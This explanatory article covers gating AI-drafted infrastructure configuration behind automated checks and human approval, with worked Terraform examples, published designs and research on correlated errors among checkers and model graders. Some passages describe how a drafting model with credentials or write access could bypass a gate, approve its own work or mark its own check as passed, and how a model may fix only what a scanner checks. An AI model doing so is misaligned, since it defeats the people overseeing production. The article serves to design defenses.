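# Gating Machine-Generated Configuration: Automated Checks and Human Approval before Production

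## What machine-generated configuration is and why it is gated

Configuration means the settings, separate from program code, that determine how software, a network or a cloud service behaves. It is machine-generated when a computer program or an AI model writes it instead of a person. Ordinary programs have long generated configuration from templates, and organisations have recently begun to let large language models draft it from plain-English requests.

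In a gated arrangement, the model's draft is called a candidate. It must pass automated checks and get a person's approval before it reaches production, the live system customers depend on. These checks and approvals together make up the gate.

### Three examples

*Configuration Design and Best Practices*, a chapter of Google's handbook for engineers who keep large systems running, divides a system into the software, the data it works on and the configuration. People use configuration to change what the system does without a slow rebuild of the software.

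A definition of cloud storage shows what this looks like. It belongs to infrastructure as code, files from which a tool creates servers, storage, networks and permissions. The tool here is CloudFormation, from Amazon's cloud service:

```
Resources:
  PayrollRecords:
    Type: AWS::S3::Bucket
    Properties:
      PublicAccessBlockConfiguration:
        BlockPublicPolicy: true
        RestrictPublicBuckets: true
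      Tags:
        - Key: CostCentre
          Value: finance
```

CloudFormation creates a file store from these lines. The two lines that end in "true" guard against access policies that would open the store to the public, and changing "true" to "false" removes that safeguard. The tag at the bottom records who pays.

A firewall rule can be a single line. For example, `allow tcp from 10.0.0.0/8 to any port 22` lets machines on a company's internal network open remote administration sessions. If someone widens the address range to the whole internet, any stranger can try to log in. If someone deletes the line, the administrators may lock themselves out. Google gives this accident as its example of what one bad rule can do.

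The smallest case is a feature setting, a single number that controls how many users see something new. The Morning Paper's *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (2015), a summary of a paper about the company's systems, gives the example of choosing between 1%, 5% and 10% of users. An engineer who types 50 instead of 5 exposes ten times as many people to an unfinished feature.

### Why a small error can do large harm

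Machine-generated configuration is gated partly because changes, including mistakes, spread quickly. At Meta, a change can take effect on more than a million servers within seconds, according to the company's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*. Meta's *Limiting the Blast Radius* adds that a bad change may also break the internal tools that engineers need to find and undo it. In one case at Meta, an engineer set a timeout (how long a program waits for an answer before giving up) too low, and logins failed across a whole data-centre region. The other regions never received the change because the company was trying it in that region alone.

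Configuration also seldom has tests of its own. Program code usually changes in small steps, with reviews and tests, whereas configuration, according to Google, often lives in an untested or even untestable environment. Xu and Legunsen (2019), in *Configuration Testing*, explain that a program's existing tests do not fill the gap because they use values its developers wrote into them, while production uses values somebody chose later, and nobody can try every combination in advance. They propose rerunning the tests with the exact values about to go live. In a preliminary trial on 45 known configuration faults in four open-source data systems, this method caught all 45, and for 43 of them the old tests needed no hand-editing. Because the faults were known beforehand, the trial does not predict a catch rate for new ones. It does suggest that the lack of tests is due more to habit than to any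 technical barrier.

Volume makes both problems worse. Xu and Legunsen cite Facebook's report that its staff committed configuration changes thousands of times a day, more often than code changes. By 2024, Meta counted over 100,000 configuration changes daily, many of them from automation. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) attributes most cloud failures in its data to configuration errors, and *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) attributes 24.5% of incidents to configuration, about half of them simply wrong settings. Both papers appeared before AI models wrote many infrastructure files, so they are evidence about the stakes of configuration errors but provide little evidence about models that draft configuration.

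### Files from models and files from programs

There are good reasons to generate configuration by machine. *Robotron*, an account of Facebook's network management, points out that moving one circuit between two routers can require changes to addresses, routing sessions and interfaces. A person making these changes by hand can easily miss one. According to a 2016 PyCon talk abstract, engineers at Facebook wrote short Python programs, and a build step produced the configuration file from them. Similarly, Amazon's Cloud Development Kit turns a developer's Python or TypeScript code into a CloudFormation file.

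A generator of this kind normally gives the same file for the same input, so once an engineer fixes a fault in a template, every later file is free of it. A drafting model writes each file afresh, and its errors vary from one file to the next. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 100 editing tasks in the Cloud Development Kit, with five independent attempts at each. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 28% of the tasks on a single attempt and 47% at least once in five attempts. These models date from early 2025 and their success rates are out of date, but the inconsistency has persisted in later models. Engineers at the financial data company Bloomberg stopped using a model to sort software packages into types because it could classify the same package differently on different runs.

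Test results generalize further for a template than for a drafting model. A few well-chosen cases can show a lot about a template because it handles every input the same way. A drafting model's pass rate is an average over requests and attempts, and it applies only to the model version and instructions tested.

The two methods can also be combined. *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two campaigns to modernise how the company builds and packages its software. For Python packages, the model wrote the new packaging configuration. For C++ projects, it only read the old build file and extracted the source files, libraries and options into a structured record. An automated check tested the record, and templates produced the new build file. Errors in that file could then come only from a bad extraction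 or a template bug, and engineers could fix a template bug once for every project. The teams that owned the software accepted 34.2% of the C++ proposals and 10.5% of the Python ones. The division of labour does not explain the whole difference, because the C++ projects were also more alike and their proposals arrived already compiled and tested.

Statistics that combine all machine authors can mislead. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, sorted 349,156 pull requests (proposed changes that others can review before accepting them) to infrastructure files on the code-hosting site GitHub, all from January 2025 to May 2026. Ordinary bots opened 31.8% of them, and AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step work with software tools, opened 11.1%. Version upgrades made up 88.2% of the bots' proposals. The agents' work was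 much closer to that of people, and agents that worked openly under their own name created new infrastructure in 34.0% of their proposals, against 21.4% for humans. A figure for "automated changes" in this collection would therefore mainly describe version upgrades.

The agents' share is growing fast. Barrak and colleagues found fewer than 100 agent proposals a month before May 2025 and 8,057 in May 2026, nearly a quarter of that month's total. This may be an undercount, because proposals from agents that left no trace in the record were counted as human. Meta's *Trust But Canary* (2026) concludes that as AI makes developers faster, it increases the need for safeguards.

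### Drafting, checking and approving

A gate divides the work among a model that drafts the candidate configuration, automated checks that test it, and a person responsible for the system who approves or rejects it. These roles are separate because whoever proposes a change should not be the only one to evaluate it.

Security practice had this principle long before language models. NIST, the US standards institute, lists separation of duties in its catalogue of security controls, so that nobody can abuse their powers without an accomplice. Similarly, staff must test, validate and document a configuration change before they finalise it, according to the NIST text reproduced in CSF Tools' *CM-3*. Open Security Architecture, which also reproduces the NIST text, describes boards that review and approve proposed changes, and includes a stricter control that requires dual authorisation for chosen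 components.

NIST cites abuse of privileges as its concern, but the everyday concern with a drafting model is error. A model that has misread a request may well misread it again when asked to check its own answer. A check that works differently is more likely to expose the mistake.

Engineers have acted on that reasoning. In *AgenticDB* (2026), a framework for tuning databases, a model proposes new settings and a separate validator checks them without any model reasoning. The validator is meant to catch parameters that the model has invented or misunderstood. It looks up each name, converts the units, compares the value with its permitted range and the hardware's limits, and then examines the proposal as a whole. Rejected proposals go back to the model for revision. At Bloomberg, Corchero and colleagues handed over more of the drafting as better models appeared, but none of the verification,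 because a single missed error could harm hundreds of repositories.

Automated checks and human approvers also do different jobs. A check applies the same test to every candidate, however many there are, but someone has to write that test first. An approver can ask whether anyone wanted the change.

### Four levels of correctness

A candidate can be right in one respect and wrong in another. Four levels are worth keeping apart:

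1. Well-formed: the fields have permitted names, types and structure. A schema check tests this.
2. Complete: every required item is present. A completeness check, often a template, tests this.
3. Compliant: the candidate obeys the organisation's written rules, such as "storage must be encrypted". A policy check tests this, and a scanner is a tool that runs many policy checks at once.
4. Faithful to intent: the candidate makes the system do what the person who asked for the change wants.

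The payroll store can fail at any of them. If `BlockPublicPolicy` is misspelled, the file is no longer well-formed. If the company requires a cost centre and the file leaves it out, the file is incomplete. If the public-access lines are set to "false", the file breaks a rule against exposed storage. The finance team might instead have asked for its auditors to have read access to the existing payroll store. If the model had responded with the definition above, the file would have correct fields, a cost centre and closed access, but it would create a second, empty store and the auditors still could not read anything.

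Researchers define these levels slightly differently. In *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) score generated files separately for syntax, deployment, user intent and security. A file deploys if Amazon's cloud accepts it and creates what it describes. Deployment is best understood as a test rather than a further level, because a malformed value can make it fail as easily as a missing part can.

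The levels also do not form a strict sequence. For example, a marketing team may want a public store for its brochures in a company that forbids public storage. A candidate that does exactly what the team asked will fail the policy check, and a person then has to decide whether to uphold the rule or grant the request.

Intent is the hardest level to test because it is seldom written down in a form that a program can check. Xu and Legunsen discuss a setting that names the key file one server uses to log in to another during a failure. A validator can confirm that the file exists, that the program can read it and that its contents look like a key, but the only way to learn whether the key opens the connection is to try it. Xu and Legunsen cite studies in which such "legal" misconfigurations, whose values satisfy every specification but do not produce the intended behaviour, made up 46.3% to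 61.9% of the misconfigurations that had harmed production.

### What the evidence has to measure

That range covers only faults that reached production, after existing checks had presumably removed many of the simpler ones, so it cannot be used to work out how many faults the checks stopped. To judge a gate, one needs to know what share of all faulty candidates each part stops, how many false alarms (rejections of sound candidates) it raises, and how much delay it adds.

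Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidates are faulty, and that a check rejects 80 of those and 90 of the 900 sound ones. It has caught 80% of the faulty candidates, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. But the engineers who deal with its 170 rejections will notice that more than half of them are wrong.

False alarms also accumulate as checks multiply. If one rejection is enough to block a candidate, and the checks' false alarms are independent, the chance that a sound candidate gets through is the product of the individual chances:

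P(pass | sound) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

In a hypothetical case from Meta, a safe change passes all three checks 86% of the time. With three more checks, the rate drops to 23%. Removing the least reliable check raises it to 76%, at the risk of missing problems that only that check would have caught. Meta's example concerns health checks on live servers during a staged rollout, which releases a change to a small part of the system first. The same arithmetic applies to any gate that requires a change to pass every check.

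Gates can delay changes by anywhere from minutes to months. The regional test that stopped the login failure takes ten minutes, and an earlier stage takes another ten to twenty. Meta accepts that some changes cannot wait that long, such as security settings and changes that steer traffic away from overloaded machines. Human decisions take longer. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) found that when AI agents changed deployment infrastructure together with application code, the median time to acceptance rose by about 13 hours. At Bloomberg, owners had made no decision on 57.7% of the C++ changes and 67.7% of the Python ones two months or more after the proposals went out. These were low-priority improvements without a deadline, and owners would presumably have decided sooner on an urgent change.

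Undecided candidates complicate the count because they are neither missed faults nor false alarms. Rejections are ambiguous too. Corchero and colleagues followed up 51 repositories whose owners had rejected the Python proposal. In 34 of them, the owners later made the same migration themselves, and in 14 of those cases they reused most of the machine-generated work.

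## How a gated pipeline works, from request to production

A gated pipeline turns a person's request into a change in a live system through drafting, checks and approval. Checks that take little time and few resources usually come first. A schema check requires only the file and finishes almost at once, whereas a trial deployment requires a spare copy of the system and an approval requires somebody's attention. Real pipelines combine or omit some of the steps below.

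Suppose a compliance officer needs a place to keep audit logs, the records of who did what in a company's systems. She asks for a storage bucket, a named container for files in the cloud. It must encrypt its contents, block public access and keep every log for 365 days.

### The request and the draft

A request can arrive as a sentence or as a form. A form is easier to check, because a program can later compare a number in its own field with the number in the candidate. *Build AI-assisted firewall workflows with Ansible Automation Platform* (Zdyb, 2026) describes a design published by Red Hat that starts with a ticket containing separate fields for the source, destination, protocol and port. Before the model drafts a rule, the automation checks the firewalls for drift, meaning differences between their recorded and running configurations. A draft based on an outdated record could look right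 but be wrong for the devices.

If the officer herself types 36 instead of 365, the pipeline will treat 36 as her intent. Only a rule that separately encodes the retention requirement, or a person who knows it from another source, can then stop the change.

The model drafts the configuration from the request and reference material about the system. Apache SeaTunnel, an open-source tool that moves data between other systems, has more than 150 connectors, each with 20 to 50 options. Its designers assume in *Design* that no model has learned them all, so their drafting tool looks up the options for the connectors a request needs and puts only those into the model's instructions. The tool also groups conditional options with the conditions that make them valid, which the designers call their most effective measure against invented or misplaced options.

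Some requests lack information needed for the draft. In Zdyb's design, if the firewalls have no application definition for the requested port, the workflow stops and the model writes in the ticket that an engineer must create one. SeaTunnel's tool prompts the user only when no reasonable default exists, so some of its drafts will contain guesses.

For the audit logs, the model writes a short file for Terraform, an infrastructure-as-code tool from the company HashiCorp:

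```
module "audit_logs" {
  source            = "./modules/log-bucket"
  owner             = "compliance"
  encrypted         = true
  public            = false
  delete_after_days = 36
}
```

The `source` line points to the company's existing template for building a log bucket, and the other lines fill in its settings. The model has dropped a digit from the retention period, so the bucket will work normally but delete each log after 36 days. The company may not notice until an auditor asks for a record from three months ago.

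### Schema, completeness and policy checks

The schema check compares the file with the definitions of the permitted fields. In Terraform, according to HashiCorp's *terraform validate command*, it covers syntax, internal consistency, attribute names and value types, and does not consult the cloud provider. It would reject `delete_after = 36`, because the template has no field of that name, and `delete_after_days = "a year"`, because the field takes a number. It would accept both 36 and 365 for that field, because both are numbers. When a draft fails, the pipeline usually returns the error message to the model for another attempt. Apache SeaTunnel allows three such rounds.

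The completeness check compares the draft with a list of items that every log bucket must have: an owner, an encryption setting, a public-access setting and a retention period. The draft has all four, so it passes. Requiring a field can do some harm, because a model that finds no retention period in the request may guess one, and the check will then pass a draft it would have stopped if the field had been left blank. One remedy is to let the model enter "not stated" and send every such draft to a person.

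How much the policy check catches depends on how specific its rules are. Three possible rules for the deletion period are:

```
every log bucket must set delete_after_days
every audit-log bucket must set delete_after_days to 365 or more
delete_after_days must equal the number in the request
```

The first rule requires only that some retention period exists, so the faulty draft passes. The 365-day minimum rejects it, if the check can identify which buckets hold audit logs. If the check relies on a label that the model wrote, a mislabelled draft will pass, so the label should come from the request form. The minimum also allows 3,650 days, which would cost more and might break a privacy rule on how long the company may keep personal data. Comparing the draft with the request catches both wrong numbers but not a typing error by the officer. The minimum would catch the error if she typed 36,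 so it makes sense to run both checks.

A policy rule can also reject valid settings. The model in *AgenticDB*, the database-tuning framework, once proposed changing how far simultaneous transactions can affect one another. The database supports that setting, but the change would have altered what the performance test was measuring, so the validator rejected it. This took less than a hundredth of a second, while applying the setting, running the test and undoing the change would have taken about 90 seconds.

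### Dry run and trial deployment

A dry run compares the candidate with the live system and lists what would change. Terraform's plan command does this without touching anything, as HashiCorp documents. For the audit bucket, the plan would look roughly like this:

```
+ create storage bucket "audit-logs"
    encrypted         = true
    public            = false
    delete_after_days = 36
Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy.
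```

The dry run is good at exposing side effects. If someone renames an existing bucket, the file changes by one word, but the plan shows that Terraform will destroy the old bucket and create another. A pipeline can run policy checks on the plan as well as on the file. HashiCorp's *Run modes and options* describes a hosted service that prepares a preview when someone opens a pull request and checks that preview against the organisation's policies. An engineer can also restrict a plan to selected parts of the system, but the service then checks only the planned changes in those parts. HashiCorp advises against doing this routinely, and an administrator can forbid it with a policy.

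A plan shows what the file requests, even if a number in the file is wrong. It can also miss problems on the provider's side. For example, another customer may already own the bucket's name, and the company would discover this only when it tried to create the bucket.

A trial deployment finds such obstacles by applying the candidate in a sandbox, a separate environment without real customers or data. Apache SeaTunnel's earlier checks only parse the configuration, so it leaves connectivity and mismatched data formats to real execution. AgenticDB encountered a fault of this kind in PostgreSQL, a widely used database. The model proposed shortening the database's log of changes while leaving on the processes that send that log to other servers. PostgreSQL cannot start with that combination, but the proposal passed the validator and the conflict appeared only at the restart. A rule could have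 caught the conflict, which PostgreSQL's documentation describes, but the validator tests only for conflicts that someone has listed.

The audit bucket passes its sandbox tests. It encrypts a sample log, denies access to an unauthorised user and returns the log to an authorised one. The tests finish in minutes, so they don't reach the first deletion, which would come on day 36. Sandboxes also carry less data and traffic than production, so they can miss faults that depend on load. A candidate that fails goes back to the model or to an engineer. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes a setting that blocks a merge until the change has deployed successfully to a chosen environment.

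### The approver's view

The approver receives the request, the candidate, the check results and the plan, and can approve, reject or ask for a revision. In the audit example every check has passed, unless the company wrote one of the stricter rules. The error is one number in a plan that may run to hundreds of lines, and the approver will catch it only by remembering or looking up what the officer asked for. A better view sets the two side by side:

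| Setting | Requested | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted | yes | yes |
| Open to the public | no | no |
| Days before deletion | 365 | **36** |

An ordinary program should build this table from the form and the plan. If the drafting model writes the summary, it may write that the bucket keeps logs "for one year, as requested" even if the file sets a different period. Zdyb's design carries the same risk, because the model writes both the rationale for the first approver and the change details for the second. The first approver, however, also gets the proposed rule and can check the rationale against it.

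Even a good table covers only the questions on the form. The approver may also know that a lawsuit obliges the company to keep these logs longer, or that another team already runs a suitable bucket.

### Staged rollout and rollback

In a staged rollout, the company might send one department's logs to the new bucket first and add the others as long as measurements stay normal. This catches faults that show up quickly in error rates, response times or failed logins. But even a month-long rollout would finish before the bucket deleted anything.

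Rollback restores an earlier configuration when something goes wrong, so the pipeline must keep earlier versions and have rules for when to restore them. Terraform does not roll back automatically if it fails partway through a change, as the training site KodeKloud notes, so the pipeline around it must do so. In Zdyb's design, the automation rolls back if deployment fails and merges the pull request only after deployment succeeds, so the main copy of the files contains only changes that have been deployed to the firewalls. AgenticDB first tries to repair the faulty setting. If that fails, it restores the last safe configuration and then confirms that the database is available.

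Zdyb's rollback is triggered by a failed deployment, which is easy to detect. It would not be triggered by a firewall rule that deploys cleanly but admits too much traffic. Some damage also remains after the faulty setting is fixed. If the company corrects the audit bucket on day 50, the logs from the first two weeks are already gone.

### What makes approval binding

Approval protects production only if no change can reach production without it and the deployed change is the one the person approved. Meeting both conditions requires four arrangements.

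The drafting model must have no production credentials, because with them it could bypass the gate. The head of BackBox, a network-automation company, warned of a large customer that realised it had effectively given an AI system enough access to start changing the network by itself (Dubie, 2026, *BackBox brings AI to network automation but keeps humans in control*). In Zdyb's design the credentials stay with Ansible, Red Hat's automation software, which applies approved changes. Anthropic publishes sample settings for Claude Code, its programming agent, that stop the agent's commands from reading stored cloud credentials and remote-login keys. The model must also be unable to write to the approval records, or it could approve its own work.

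The pipeline must apply exactly the version that was approved. According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, Terraform computes a new plan unless the user gives it a saved one, and the new plan may differ from the approved one if the live system has changed since. When given a saved plan, Terraform treats this as approval and performs the operations in the file without asking for confirmation, so the pipeline has to control who can submit one. HashiCorp's hosted service discards a saved plan if Terraform's record of the system changes before confirmation. According to a reply on the company's forum, under *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, Terraform detects an outdated plan by comparing a counter in the current record with the value stored in the plan when it was made. A change that someone makes by hand in the cloud provider's console does not raise the counter, so this comparison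 will miss it.

Any edit made after approval must void the approval. GitHub can store the exact diff a reviewer approved and cancel the approval if it changes, but a repository's administrators have to turn this on. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* warns that buggy code can otherwise reach the main branch without review, and that an attacker could add dangerous code just before the merge. An error could also return by accident if an approver corrects 36 to 365 and approves the file, and the model then regenerates it to fix the formatting.

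Finally, the approver must not be the requester. GitHub can require approval from someone other than the last person to push a change, but this may be too weak when a model drafts the change. If the model pushes from its own account, the engineer who instructed it can approve the change without anyone else being involved. The pipeline therefore needs to record who made the request and prevent that person from approving it. GitHub can also require approval from the designated owner of particular files, so that retention settings, for instance, always go to the compliance team.

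These protections have gaps that an organisation needs to close. GitHub lets administrators exempt people, teams or apps from the rules. By default, anyone with write access can also set the result of a required check. A drafting model usually needs write access to propose changes, so in principle it could mark the check on its own change as passed. Administrators can prevent this by requiring the check's result to come from a specific app.

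### What the standards require

In NIST's catalogue of security controls, CM-3, on configuration change control, requires an organisation to decide which changes need control, review each one, approve or disapprove it after considering its effects on security and privacy, and keep a record. An enhancement, CM-3(1), adds automated mechanisms that prohibit a change until the designated approvals arrive and highlight proposals that have waited too long for a decision. AC-5, on separation of duties, requires the organisation to identify the duties it must divide among different people and to set access rights accordingly.

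Neither control explicitly forbids people from approving their own requests. AC-5 lets the organisation choose which duties to separate. P-SSCRM, a framework for managing software supply chain risks, gives a more concrete example in *G.3.2 Separation of duties*, where an organisation can deny contracted developers the right to move code they wrote into production. Dual authorisation, CM-5(4) in the catalogue, is the strictest, because it requires two qualified people to approve and implement the change.

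NIST describes AC-5 as dividing functions among individuals or roles, which doesn't fit a drafting model well. AC-6 gives a more direct reason to withhold production credentials from the model, because it limits users and "processes acting on behalf of users" to the access their tasks require.

How much of this is compulsory depends on the system. FedRAMP is the US government's programme for authorising the cloud services its agencies use. Its *Configuration Management (CM)* lists requirements for three classes of service, of which Class D has the most. CM-3 applies to Classes C and D but not to Class B. Only Class D requires the automatic block on unapproved changes or a separate test environment, and no class requires dual authorisation. A Class C service can therefore meet CM-3 with a procedure that staff follow, without software to enforce each approval.

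### Published designs with a human approver

The designs below show how engineers have put these parts together. They are not evidence that the gates stop faulty configuration.

Zdyb's firewall workflow has two approvals. An engineer approves the pull request with the proposed rules, and then a change advisory board, a group that reviews planned changes, approves the deployment. The demonstration covered three requests in a small lab with two firewalls, a router, and two containers standing in for an application client and a database server. An existing rule covered part of the path for the first request, so the model proposed one rule on one firewall. The second needed rules on both firewalls, and the third was the one that stopped for lack of an application definition. The eleven published steps include no separate policy check or dry run between the draft and the engineer's approval, so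 an organisation adopting the workflow would probably want to add them.

Anthropic's design for Claude Code uses hooks, scripts that run before the agent acts and can allow the action, block it or ask for confirmation. Its worked example controls software releases for an insurer's customer portal, but the same mechanism can block edits to infrastructure files when the edits have no change ticket. The agent can release to the development environment freely. Releases to staging, a rehearsal copy of the system, need confirmation from the person running the session, who is probably the person who wanted the release. For production, the script looks up a change ticket and allows the release only if the ticket shows that a release manager approved that exact version. Production is therefore the only environment in the example that reliably involves a second person. If the script fails to start,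 times out or cannot read its input, Claude Code blocks the release.

Anthropic also lists ways around this gate. The script identifies each environment by the name of its deployment server, and whoever adds a server chooses its name, so a server called "deploy-dev" could point at production. An engineer who alters the session's environment could also change the script's result. Anthropic therefore recommends that the production server check the ticket too, which is stronger because that check runs on a machine that neither the engineer nor the agent controls. Engineers can switch off a hook defined in a project's settings, but they cannot use their own settings to switch off one that the company manages centrally.

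Dubie reports that, according to BackBox, automations written by its AI product cannot run until an administrator has reviewed and approved them. Some vendors treat human approval as temporary. Techzine's *Red Hat makes Ansible the execution layer for agentic AI systems* reports that Red Hat advises having people approve the first automation scripts an AI writes, then moving to automated approval as confidence grows.

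### Published designs without a human approver

AgenticDB applies every change its validator accepts. The validator rejects types of change not permitted at the current stage of tuning, and in one case it rejected an operating-system parameter that did not exist on the machine. The model must state whether each change needs a restart, and the validator checks the answer against the database's own information. The researchers used a test server with artificial workloads, where a failed restart affects no users. In production, the PostgreSQL failure would have caused an outage until the recovery component repaired it.

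Triolo, Valcarenghi and Paolini (2026), in *An LLM-Driven Traffic-Control xApp for Dynamic 5G RAN Intents*, built a controller for the radio part of a mobile network and tested it with emulated radio links. A human operator states the intent, such as a limit on delay or lost data, but does not approve the configurations that the language model writes to meet it. Approving each one would defeat the controller's purpose, because the model decides in about a second and a half and can decide again whenever the intent changes or a timer fires.

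A validator checks the model's output before it reaches the network. It compares the output against a schema and discards any component that is not on a list of permitted ones. Then it clips numbers to a permitted range. For example, the limit on persistent queueing delay must lie between 5 and 100 milliseconds, so a proposal of 500 becomes 100. If the configuration is still invalid, the controller installs a default that the designers chose.

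Clipping out-of-range values to the nearest permitted value keeps the network running, but it can produce a configuration that neither the model nor the operator chose. Discarding one component and keeping the rest can do the same, since the model may have selected the components to work together. If the permitted range were 30 to 3,650 days, the validator would leave the audit bucket's value of 36 days unchanged. If the range started at 365, the validator would correct the value to 365, but unless it also recorded the correction, nobody would learn that the model had misread the request.

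## What separate checks can catch in theory, and when they fail together

Most of the designs described so far run several checks in a row, so that one can catch faults that another misses. How much protection this gives depends on how many faults each check catches and whether the checks tend to miss the same ones.

### The missed-fault formula

Suppose that a share p of candidates is faulty, and that three checks catch shares c₁, c₂ and c₃ of the faulty ones. If the checks are independent, so that a miss by one makes a miss by another neither more nor less likely, the share of all candidates that are faulty and still get through is:

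p(1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)(1 − c₃)

Suppose 300 of 1,000 drafts are faulty, and three checks in sequence catch 40%, 50% and 60% of the faulty drafts that reach them, with no false alarms. The first check leaves 180 faulty drafts, the second leaves 90 and the third leaves 36. The company then releases 700 sound drafts and 36 faulty ones, so 4.9% of its releases are faulty.

If all three checks look for the same kinds of fault, and the weaker two find nothing that the strongest misses, 120 faults get through and 14.6% of the released drafts are faulty. Testing the checks one at a time would not reveal this overlap, because each has the same catch rate as before. Checks can also do better than independence predicts. If each specialised in faults that the others miss, three checks with the same catch rates could in principle catch all 300.

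A new check therefore helps only by catching faults that the others miss. If the third check catches 60% of all faults but only 20% of the 90 that reach it, it removes 18 faults instead of 54. If a gate stops at the first rejection, nobody learns whether the later checks would have caught the same fault. To find out, an organisation can run every check on a set of drafts with known faults and record which faults each check catches.

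Checks can overlap even when they have nothing to do with one another, because some faults are harder to find than others. Imagine that half of all faults are easy and half are hard, and that each of two checks misses 10% of the easy ones and 90% of the hard ones. Each check misses half of all faults, so independence predicts that both will miss 25%. The true figure is 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.9², or 41%. In general, if m is the chance that a fault escapes a check, and it is the same for both checks, then:

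P(both miss) = (mean of m)² + variance of m

The variance is zero only if every fault is equally hard to find.

At the same rates, ten times as many drafts would produce ten times as many missed faults, or 360 in the independent case. To keep the number at 36, the gate would have to miss 1.2% of faulty drafts instead of 12%. A fourth independent check that catches 90% of faulty drafts would achieve that, but few checks are both that effective and that independent of the others.

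False alarms also grow with volume. If each of the three checks wrongly rejects 5% of sound drafts, independently of the others, about 100 of the 700 sound drafts will fail at least one check. At 15 minutes each, clearing them takes 25 hours, or 250 hours at ten times the volume. If the engineers who clear them also approve candidates, they have less time for each approval and will probably catch fewer faults. An extra check that catches few faults and often raises false alarms can therefore make the whole gate worse.

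### The specification problem

A check compares a candidate with something written, such as a schema, a rule or a request form. The specification problem is that a candidate can pass every check and still be wrong if the written version differs from what people wanted.

Suppose a company wants to recover its customer database after a disaster, and its rule reads "every database must have daily backups". A draft configuration turns on daily backups but stores them in the same building as the database. The draft obeys the rule, but one fire could destroy both the database and its backups. A second scanner with the same rule would also pass the draft. A model that edits a draft until the scanner reports no violations may fix only what the scanner checks.

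In the formula, every check has a catch rate of zero for such faults. If 30 of the 300 faulty drafts are of this kind, and the three independent checks catch 40%, 50% and 60% of the other 270, about 32 of the 270 get through along with all 30, for a total of 62 instead of 36. More checks of the same sort can reduce the 32, but the 30 will remain until someone corrects the written rule or compares the draft with its purpose.

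*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI models to build and test software, argues that a panel of models, whatever its size, judges the work against a specification it did not write and cannot question. That is slightly too strong, because a model told that the backups were for disaster recovery might flag where the draft had put them. But someone would have to write that purpose down first, and could get it wrong or leave something out.

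### Separately written programs

Engineers tested the independence assumption long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. This method, like a checker that works out its own answer and compares it with the draft, relies on different authors seldom making the same mistake.

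*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a direct test of that assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

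Individually, 23 of the 27 programs were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

Four of the programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision the programs used. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson attributed these faults to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical methods, not to the specification. Every fault that programs shared appeared in programs from both universities, so a common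 teacher does not explain the shared faults.

The experiment covered a single problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if versions failed independently, not that it is useless. Butler and Finelli went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems require.

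Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined 23 models with three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200-test screen. On the million tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, against 115 expected. This comparison understates the overlap, because one very faulty program accounts for most of the expected figure. The 13 programs written in Pascal had 419 joint failures, against three expected.

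The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Changing the language or vendor often did not change which inputs caused failures. Of 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Some of the less common failures came from an ambiguity in the specification about how to measure an angle.

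Majority voting still helped. Failures per million averaged 387 for single programs and 131 for groups of three, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419. Voting removed the rare mistakes of individual programs but could not remove a mistake that two of the three shared.

### How alike language models' errors are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a second collection, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, against 13% by chance. Mistakes were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when those came from different companies and had different designs.

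Shared errors matter when one model grades another, because the grader will accept a wrong answer it would have given itself. In Kim and colleagues' data, graders overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency in nine graders that marked answers without an answer key. A large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions. Graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

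Both papers used models that newer ones have since replaced, but results from 2026 support the same conclusion. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, even though at least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4%. The best single model scored 90.5%.

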